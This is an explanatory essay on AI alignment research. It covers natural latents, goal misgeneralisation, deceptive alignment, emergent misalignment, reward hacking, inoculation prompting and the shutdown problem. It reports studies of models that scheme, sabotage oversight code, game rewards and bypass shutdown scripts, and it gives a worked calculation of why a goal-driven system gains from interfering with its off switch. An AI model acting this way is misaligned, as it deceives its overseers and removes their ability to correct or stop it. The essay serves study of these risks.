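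In their setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same probabilistic predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. To explain how the observations are related, Alice uses a latent variable Λ_A and Bob uses Λ_B. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which one he uses. A latent Λ is "natural" if it satisfies two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

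Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

H(Λ | X₁) is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty in bits that remains about Λ for someone who knows X₁. Mediation means that, given Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly satisfies both conditions. A thermometer in any region of the gas reveals the temperature, and distant regions have almost nothing else in common.

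Suppose a drawer contains two kinds of coin, one landing heads 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Alice takes a coin and flips it 2,000 times. X₁ is the first thousand flips and X₂ the second. The kind of coin mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once she knows it. It is also nearly redundant, because she can identify it from the majority result in either batch with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error.

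The theorem has a short proof in the exact case. By redundancy, Alice's latent Λ_A is a function of X₁ alone, f₁(X₁), and also a function of X₂ alone, f₂(X₂). If Bob's latent Λ_B mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_B, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both always equal Λ_A, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they do not vary. So Λ_A has only one possible value for each value of Λ_B.

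Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if it is redundant. So if her latent also satisfies mediation, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when it is natural.

The theorem also holds approximately. Let ε_m be the amount by which Bob's latent falls short of mediation, measured as a KL divergence, and let ε_r be the most uncertainty that either observation leaves about Alice's. Then

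H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_m + 2ε_r

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The bias mediates exactly between two batches of a thousand flips. They take the median of the first batch as the redundant variable, which records whether most of the flips were heads or tails. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. The theorem then implies that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

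However, neither variable is natural in this example. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, both batches of a thousand flips will contain about 700 heads, and knowing only that heads won does not explain such close agreement. The exact bias does explain it, but one batch is only enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias is a compromise, because coarser rounding makes the rounded value easier to recover from one batch but leaves more of the resemblance between the batches unexplained.

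The theorem's assumptions limit what it shows about advanced AI. Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions of X₁ and X₂ and on how to separate the two. In the vault example, the predictor is useful because it predicts better than people do, and it will disagree with them most about plans that involve tampering. People and the predictor could still agree about ordinary diamonds in ordinary vaults, and the theorem allows them to disagree about other observations, but its guarantee would then cover only the familiar cases.

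The error bound is also an average, which I think is the more serious limitation. Suppose Bob's latents settle a yes-or-no question in 999 situations out of a thousand and leave it open in the remaining one. The average uncertainty is then at most 0.001 bits. But a planner searching for futures that score well may steer into that one situation every time, just as the strictest selection of draft answers in the previous section picked out the grader's glitches. The theorem covers the situations the agents expected before anything optimised against the translation.

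### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a person's understanding of the world contains many concepts at different levels of generality. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with a system of such concepts. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags showing which questions it bears on. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

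Ordinary compression would pack all the answers into one short but unreadable file, and a clerk would have to fetch the entire file to answer any question. A separate notebook for each answer would repeat whatever the answers have in common. The best arrangement puts shared material in its own notebooks. For example, a notebook on differential equations would carry the tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics.

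*Elementary Condensation* (2026) works through a very small case. A fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two possibilities from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Together the words contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits a clerk must read under three filing systems.

| Question | Bits needed | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
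| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is word 1? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What are words 1 and 2? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| What are words 2 and 3? | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| What are all three words? | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The system that files the topic under all three words is the only one in which the clerk never has to read anything twice. Eisenstat calls such a system a perfect condensation. The topic in this example is also an exact natural latent, because any one word is enough to determine it and the words are independent given the topic.

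Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observations must correspond. For any group of observations, the latents assigned to the whole group or to larger groups containing it together hold the same information in both condensations, though the two may divide it differently between levels. A weaker version of the theorem covers imperfect condensations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one latent is shared by all the observations and every other latent belongs to a single observation. Condensation can also describe nested structure, such as clusters of points that themselves form groups.

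Demski points out that some data have no perfect condensation, or even an approximately perfect one, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. He also finds the rule about fetching notebooks artificial. If clerks could choose freely what to fetch, the best scheme would give every answer its own notebook and the shared concepts would disappear. A real mind has limited storage and thinking time, so it might organise its knowledge differently from either scheme.

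### Evidence from trained networks

Both theories describe what would follow if networks had certain kinds of internal variables, so they need evidence that real networks have them. Wentworth and Lorell offer several observations. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests they had already picked out the thing it refers to. Researchers have found many apparently human concepts inside neural networks. Networks can also be merged or grafted successfully, and Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that separately trained networks are converging on a common representation of the world.

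These observations differ in strength. People who merge language models mostly use models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, so the similarity may be inherited. Huh and colleagues' evidence is better on this point because they compared networks trained separately, some on text and others on images. They measured whether the networks represent the same items as close to one another. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Matching on which items are similar is also a weaker property than being able to compute one network's concepts from another's. And all of these networks learnt from material that people wrote or photographed, which would by itself encourage human concepts.

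*Elementary Condensation* contains a more direct experiment. It extracts three sets of candidate concepts from the internal activations of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and of some smaller networks, then calculates how well each set would condense the text. One set comes from a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features of which only a few are active at a time. Another comes from principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, and the last uses random directions as a control.

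On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". Principal component analysis did clearly better on a task where the relevant concept was which of 50 words had appeared first, because the sparse autoencoder had split that concept into many separate features, such as "the first word is gym". On random stretches of web text, no method found useful shared structure.

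So the concepts a researcher finds depend partly on the tool, which makes it harder to say whether two networks share them. The experiment's author says the biggest gap is that it did not test Eisenstat's agreement theorem. The suggested test is to train two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and compare the concepts that score well. An older essay, *The Pragmascope Idea*, proposes a harder version in which two networks with different architectures are trained on the same data and one's concepts are translated into the other's.

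The nearest theoretical result of 2026, *Concept Component Analysis*, is about large language models but does not check whether they meet the natural latent conditions. It assumes that hidden concepts z generate text. If the context x almost determines these concepts, so that H(z | x) is close to zero, and the possible continuations are varied enough, then a language model's internal representation of x is a linear mixture of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given x. Two networks that met these conditions would therefore represent x as mixtures of the same log-probabilities. But the condition on H(z | x) is weaker than redundancy, which requires a natural latent to be recoverable from each part of a passage, because it allows a concept to depend on the whole passage. The theorem also assumes that the hidden concepts exist, so it cannot show that people would recognise them.

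### Whether the concepts that matter are natural

If networks do share many of our concepts, developers could use them in two ways, according to the Shallow Review's entry on natural abstractions. They could inspect a system's safety properties in terms of its own concepts. They could also try "retargeting the search", which means finding the part of a system that acts like a utility function and making it refer to users' values instead. Both plans require the shared concepts to include those that people's values depend on.

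Critics doubt that the theory has come close to showing this. In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that the theorems then available did not support the claim that different minds converge, and that the programme had produced very few experiments. The 2025 theorem partly answers the first objection by giving the exact conditions under which translation must be possible, but the second objection is still strong.

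*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) is more sympathetic but makes a related complaint, that Wentworth and Lorell usually use gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness. The essay proposes a fixed list of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. It also links to Yudkowsky's earlier worry that an AI system might share none of our reflective concepts, and to the researcher Charlie Steiner's earlier worry that the concepts involved in human values may be too numerous.

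Commenters added some hard cases. Chairs vary enormously in shape and material, and perhaps have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. Honesty is a harder case. Someone who sets an ant trap deceives the ants, but we would hardly call that person dishonest, presumably because we do not think of ourselves as communicating with ants. A superintelligent system might regard people the same way. Another commenter thought that "dishonest" includes a judgement that the behaviour is bad, in which case a mind with other interests would have no reason to draw the line where we do.

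The theorem is a partial reply, since a concept does not have to be physical or precise to satisfy it. Alice's concept is a function of Bob's latents if her concept is redundant and his latents mediate. If each half of a person's life were enough to show whether she is honest, then any latents that fully explain the connection between the halves would determine her honesty. But the theorem guarantees only that some function exists, and that function might be extremely complicated. Bob's latent could, for example, be a complete record of the first half of the person's life.

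In the vault problem, "the diamond is there" and "a person would believe that the diamond is there" may both be functions of the predictor's state, so knowing that a function exists does not tell developers how to pick out the first. Redundancy could help a little. A real diamond affects the camera, a scale underneath it and the next day's inspection, while a picture in front of the lens affects only the camera. Requiring a concept to be recoverable from several separate measurements would therefore rule out "what the camera shows". It would not so easily rule out "what people believe", because beliefs also leave traces in many places, such as conversations and insurance records. The diamond's presence and people's beliefs about it may well both be natural latents of different parts of the world, and none of these theorems gives developers a way to specify which they mean.

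## Goals and generalisation: what training leaves inside a system

Even if a network contains a usable concept of a diamond, or of an honest answer, training still has to make its behaviour depend on that concept, and other concepts may fit the training data equally well. A network trained on one reward could learn any of several goals that earn it, just as many rewards can explain one person's behaviour.

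### The objective in training and the objective learnt

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings, but the network it produces may or may not be one.

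A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that is itself an optimiser, and the base optimiser is the gradient descent that trained it. The base objective is the loss or reward that the developers chose. The mesa-objective is whatever the network itself optimises for, which nobody chooses directly. Outer alignment means the base objective matches what the developers want, and inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective.

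Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will earn the same reward. In mazes with blue doors and red furniture, the first agent will still find the door, but the second will go to the furniture, probably by an efficient route.

Hubinger and colleagues gave several reasons to expect a trained system to learn a proxy instead of the intended objective. A proxy can take less computation. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but a child who cared only about that would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding things that hurt is much quicker. A proxy can also be simpler to specify, and gradient descent may reach it earlier because the proxy depends on fewer other parts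 of the network being in place.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments to show this kind of failure in trained agents, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but in the test it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

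They found similar results in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a marker | Target is a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

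Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's behaviour to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. One treats the behaviour as the pursuit of some reward, and the other treats it as a fixed set of reactions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but the first explanation fits better. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing some reward, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck.

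Another test showed how hard it is to identify the agent's goal. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that picks moves and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was present, with no discernible difference between the two cases. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stayed at the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent kept running to the right. So the two parts of this small system had learnt different proxies for the coin.

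Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. In the maze experiments, however, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reported an agent that learnt to generalise correctly by continuing to train in the new levels, without reward information there.

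In most of these cases, the experimenters knew which two goals they had left indistinguishable in training, so they knew what to vary. Developers of a general-purpose system would have to guess. The experiments also provide no evidence about mesa-optimisation, as Langosco and colleagues point out, because an agent can competently run to the right without searching through plans.

### Deceptive alignment

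More varied training should eventually force a capable system to learn the base objective, which is what its developers reward. Hubinger and colleagues argued that this might not be enough, because a system can know that objective without adopting it. In their example, an agent wants to reach corner B of a small grid, but its developers reward corner A. The agent plays five rounds. If it goes to B in either of the first two, the developers correct it, and from then on it wants only A. They make no corrections in the last three.

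The agent reaches B only once if it goes there immediately, but three times if it goes to A twice first and then switches. An agent that knows this and wants to reach B in as many rounds as possible will therefore behave perfectly until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and list three conditions for it. The system's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, the system must know that training is selecting it for some other objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. All three concern what the system represents internally, so good behaviour in training cannot rule them out.

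In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considers how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned model. He compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly in training. The first has the intended goal built in. The second has a goal that points to its knowledge of what the developers want. The third, which is deceptively aligned, has some other goal and behaves well in order to survive training. He thinks the third is the default outcome, though he says researchers poorly understand the tendencies of gradient descent.

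The best-known argument for this view is the counting argument, which Joe Carlsmith set out in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming must have a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well.
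4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. The simplicity argument replaces step 3 with the claim that a schemer's goal can be shorter to write down. Almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, so training can settle on a very simple one. A system with the intended goal built in must store a full specification of that goal, whereas a schemer can look up what its developers want.

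Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises its training data can give any output on other inputs. Memorising networks are therefore vastly more numerous, and by the same reasoning training should produce one. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The network generalised, although nearly every function that fits those examples is wrong about the rest. This can't be explained by bad networks being impossible, because other researchers deliberately trained networks to score almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. They found these networks close in parameter space to one that got 98.5 per cent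 on new data.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the counting argument treats every outcome as equally probable without justification. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle by Joseph Bertrand. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether someone randomly picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint. Similarly, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone describes the process that picks it.

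The best reply in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay was that one should count parameter settings rather than functions. A simple function constrains few of a network's parameters and leaves the rest free, so many settings produce it. By this count, networks that generalise are common, so the essay's parody of the counting argument fails and the question of whether schemers are common is open again. A sceptic answered that if simplicity decides the matter, counting adds nothing to the argument.

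This disagreement is easier to see as an equation. Let N_s be the number of distinct schemers that would do well in training and N_a the number of aligned models. Let p_s and p_a be the average probability of training's producing any particular one. Then

P(schemer) / P(aligned) = (N_s / N_a) × (p_s / p_a)

The counting argument addresses only the first ratio, the number of schemers per aligned model. If there are a million schemers for each aligned model, but each schemer is 2^20 (about a million) times less probable than each aligned model, the two kinds are about equally likely. So the argument cannot justify confidence that training will produce a schemer, and Belrose and Pope's parody shows how badly such reasoning can go wrong.

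But they go further and put the chance of spontaneous scheming at about 0.1 per cent or less, which requires evidence that p_s is very small. They suggest that scheming takes long chains of reasoning, which are hard for networks to implement, and sudden changes of behaviour, which training disfavours. Hubinger and colleagues had already noted that a schemer must use computation to look for its opportunity. These arguments are reasonable for small networks but less convincing for a system that already plans over long periods as part of its job, because applying that ability to its own training might be a small extra step.

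### Emergent misalignment

Language models now make it possible to study how a more complicated system generalises. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for code. Each answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention. They then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some said, for example, that AI should rule over humans. On a broader set chosen in advance the figure was about 6 per cent. The controls are what make the experiment informative:

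| Fine-tuning data | What it tests | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code, with no explanation | The main effect | Often misaligned |
| Secure code | Whether any training on code has this effect | Almost never misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Whether the code itself has this effect | Almost never misaligned |
| Examples of agreeing to harmful requests | Whether the effect is just weaker refusal | Agrees to more harmful requests, but much less often misaligned otherwise |
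| Insecure code only when a trigger appears | Whether the effect can be hidden | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |

In the security-class control, the model learnt to write the same kind of insecure code, but the requests gave an innocent reason for it. So the code alone does not explain how the original model generalised. That model seems to have learnt something closer to "the assistant harms users without telling them".

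A common explanation of emergent misalignment is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning makes the malicious kind more prominent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends a version of this view. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support. They used a model's internal activations before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules but found no strong run that learnt the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

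*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how strongly they were connected with misalignment. Three of the top five heads were in the same locations in every fine-tuned model. That suggests a shared mechanism, though heads in the same location may do different jobs in different models. Why narrow data generalises so broadly is still an open question, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

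Attempts to replicate the effect have given mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more severely misaligned (r = 0.67). Most models learnt the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90 per cent of the task performance. For models whose developers sell access but do not release intermediate versions, a lower learning rate reduced misalignment by 76.5 per cent.

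Earlier studies had reported the effect in much smaller models and with very small changes to the parameters. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate, and that the usual score does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. It therefore measures eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

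*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how an artefact can mislead. It reproduced the basic effect, and at first a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately. But this apparent recovery depended largely on the length of the responses. With lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The effect is therefore real in some models but more fragile than the first results suggested, and claims that it can be reversed quickly need controls as careful as those for claims that it exists.

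### Reward hacking and inoculation

Developers wouldn't normally train a commercial model on thousands of deliberately sabotaged programs, so a more realistic cause of emergent misalignment is reward hacking, or getting a high reward without doing the task. For instance, a model might make a program exit before its tests can fail. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about such tricks, partly by training it on synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments that they knew were vulnerable.

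At about the time in training when the model learnt to cheat, its scores for several other kinds of misbehaviour rose, although nobody had rewarded those. In one test, researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-like questions made it behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted on its own. When the researchers prevented the cheating, the broader misalignment did not develop.

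The experiment is closer to commercial practice than Betley's, but the researchers supplied the model's knowledge of the tricks and picked the vulnerable environments. It shows that a plausible mistake in specifying the reward can change how a model behaves far outside the task, but not how often this happens by accident.

The security-class control suggests that developers could stop bad behaviour from spreading by adding an innocent explanation during training. This method is called inoculation prompting. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) classes it as an engineering method for the average case. Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with an instruction saying that it always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model answered in English, still in capital letters. Similarly, telling a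 model during training that it was malicious greatly reduced its emergent misalignment once the instruction was removed.

Nevan Wichers and colleagues independently tried the method on several tasks, including coding, where the bad behaviour was passing particular tests without solving the problem. They asked for the bad behaviour during training, and the models showed less of it afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model that reward hacking was acceptable. It still cheated almost constantly, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

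The usual explanation is that training changes a model only as much as necessary. If the instruction already makes the model produce the bad behaviour, gradient descent should do little to change what the model does by default. If so, instructions that elicit the behaviour more strongly should work better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that Wichers and colleagues found this correlation. The same paper found that typical instructions often fail to elicit the behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses. Asking it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the ten or so alternatives.

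The method has side effects. In two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with explicit requests for the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) surveys cases where it suppressed a trait the developers wanted, or made both good and bad traits depend on features of the prompt.

The most serious problem is that the misalignment may still be there. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) examined inoculation prompting, mixing in harmless data, and further training on good behaviour. All three lowered the overall rate of misalignment, and the models often looked fine in standard tests. But the models became broadly misaligned again when a prompt resembled the training context, and some of these prompts were entirely benign. Developers cannot list every trigger in advance, so a low misalignment score after inoculation is weak evidence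 that the model has no bad disposition left.

In the debate over the counting argument, the results favour Belrose and Pope's view that goals follow patterns in the training data. The models generalised in ways that a person can recognise after the fact, such as from cheating to general untrustworthiness, rather than acquiring random goals. But the developers had not intended the pattern that mattered, and small changes in context altered it. None of these experiments shows deceptive alignment arising by itself in ordinary training. Betley's model stated its bad intentions openly when asked. MacDiarmid's model sometimes reasoned about hiding its aims, but its developers had arranged the conditions that produced those aims.

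### Singular learning theory

Each of these findings concerns a particular model and dataset. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a general account of which solution a learner prefers. It starts from an idealised Bayesian learner, which gives some initial probability to every setting of a network's parameters and updates on the data. The final probability of a region of settings is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

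F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the best settings in the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the parameters must be set to keep the loss close to its minimum. More exactly, the volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

With a single parameter w and a loss of w², the coefficient λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it is flatter near zero and λ is 1/4. To keep the loss below 0.0001, w must be within 0.01 of zero in the first case but only within 0.1 in the second. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In a neural network it can be much lower, because many different parameter settings compute the same function.

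The two terms favour different solutions. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, and a more precise one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20.

| Training examples | F, simple solution | F, precise solution | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | Overwhelmingly for the simple one |
| 14,000 | 1,447.7 | 1,450.9 | About 25 to 1 for the simple one |
| 15,000 | 1,548.1 | 1,542.3 | About 320 to 1 for the precise one |
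| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,230.3 | Overwhelmingly for the precise one |

The two solutions swap rank when 0.01n = 15 log n, at about n = 14,400. A learner of this kind can therefore switch abruptly from one solution to another, even though the data arrives steadily. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so the odds are only illustrative.

The formula is most useful for alignment when two solutions have the same loss. The first terms then cancel, and the odds in favour of the solution with the lower λ are n raised to the difference between the coefficients. More data of the same kind strengthens this preference. If the coin is always on the right, another million levels will not teach such a learner to pursue it. Moving the coin in a few levels, however, creates a difference in loss that grows with n. CoinRun uses reinforcement learning, not Bayesian updating, so this is an analogy, but it fits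 the result. An aligned model and a perfect schemer would also have the same loss in training, so λ would replace the vague count of possible goals. Nobody yet knows which would have the lower λ.

Researchers have begun to measure λ in real networks by letting a trained network's parameters wander at random, while favouring low loss, and seeing how far the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates a low λ. Edmund Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, because the true λ is known for these simplified networks. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, several of them at Timaeus, a small group that applies the theory to alignment, tracked the estimate as a language model of about 3 million parameters was trained. Changes in the estimate helped them divide training into stages in which the model learnt common word pairs, then longer phrases,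 then how to continue a repeated pattern.

In 2025, Einar Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for the Pythia family of language models, which have up to several billion parameters. They found that the estimate was closely related to how far they could compress a model before its performance suffered. These results make λ a believable measure of complexity, but they do not connect it to goals. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether such measurements could predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty.

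Joar Skalse, who was also one of Hubinger's co-authors in 2019, criticised the theory in a 2023 post. He accepted the theorems but denied that they explain why neural networks generalise well. Under the theory, a learner is more likely to find solutions that occupy a lot of parameter space, but whether those solutions are good depends on how parameters correspond to functions. For example, if the coefficient of each high power in a polynomial is a product of many parameters, most parameter settings make those coefficients small, so the learner is more likely to find smooth curves. The theory applies equally when the arrangement is reversed and the learner is more likely to find wiggly curves.

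This seems right, and it means that SLT cannot show from first principles that training favours honest models. Its defenders can reply that SLT identifies which property of the correspondence matters, and that researchers can measure that property in the networks people actually use. The work on compression is a step in that direction, since it links λ to a more familiar idea of simplicity.

The exact λ describes the limit as n goes to infinity, but experiments measure a finite neighbourhood. For example, a loss of w⁴ + 0.0001w² has a coefficient of 1/2 in the limit, but at loss differences above about 0.00000001 it behaves like w⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4. The finite measurement is probably the relevant one for a network trained on limited data, but the theorems no longer guarantee what it means.

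Gradient descent is also not Bayesian updating. In his talk, Hubinger cites work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who measured how often gradient descent finds a particular function. They compared this with how often the function appears when parameters are drawn at random and only those that fit the data are kept, and found the two rates fairly similar. But Hubinger also cites experiments in which several copies of one language model, fine-tuned on the same data, generalised very differently, which suggests that the path training takes sometimes matters.

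Emergent misalignment would be a good test of whether the theory can explain anything about goals. In 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice but behave well otherwise, by penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. This narrow solution was less efficient than the broadly misaligned one, and less stable when they disturbed its parameters. SLT would lead us to expect a difference in this direction if the broad solution has the lower λ. A stronger test would be to estimate λ for both solutions first, predict how much contrary data would change the outcome, and then train the model to check.

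## Correction: whether a goal-directed system will let itself be changed

Nobody can be sure which goal a system has learned in training, so developers will want to be able to change the system or switch it off later. This is easy with most software. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, has no model of being shut down and no way to prevent it. A system that understood its situation and could act in the world might be able to prevent it. Theorists therefore ask whether such a system would have a reason to do so, and whether its designers could remove that reason.

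### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Let V_on be the value, by the machine's own goal, of carrying on, and V_off the value of being shut down. If the machine leaves its off switch alone, people press it with probability g. If it interferes, at a cost c, they press it with a lower probability f. Its expected gain from interfering is

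(g − f) × (V_on − V_off) − c

With V_on = 100, V_off = 0, g = 0.1 and f = 0.01, interfering is worthwhile if the system loses less than 9 units of value by doing it. The same calculation applies whether the goal is coffee, paperclips or cancer research, so theorists expect many different goals to give a system a reason to interfere.

By the same formula, the argument fails if the machine cannot affect the switch, if the drawbacks of interfering outweigh the benefits, or if the machine's goal makes V_on no higher than V_off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that survival can help with one of them while harming the rest. Arguments for existential risk need an even stronger premise, that the system would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe, which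 would set back a great many goals. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong, so it should lower V_on.

This last reply works only if the machine's goal gives weight to what the request reveals. If training has left the machine with a goal that ignores human welfare, the request raises g and leaves V_on unchanged, so the machine has more reason to interfere.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to show that trained agents would often have reason to avoid shutdown. They start with any reward function that fits the training data and makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. They then swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The new reward function fits the training data equally well, but shutdown is no longer the best choice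 if the agent cares enough about the future. If there are many such states, only a small minority of the reward functions that fit the training data favour shutdown.

That shows a danger only if training is equally likely to produce each reward, an assumption that is also the weak point of the counting argument for scheming. Thorstad objects that a model that has learnt not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake just because it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

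Experiments on language models are suggestive but hard to interpret. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less for the OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions also explained how to comply. Ambiguous instructions probably account for much of the result. Still, a model that bypasses shutdown to finish its maths problems fits the theoretical argument quite well, since that argument doesn't depend on the model wanting to live.

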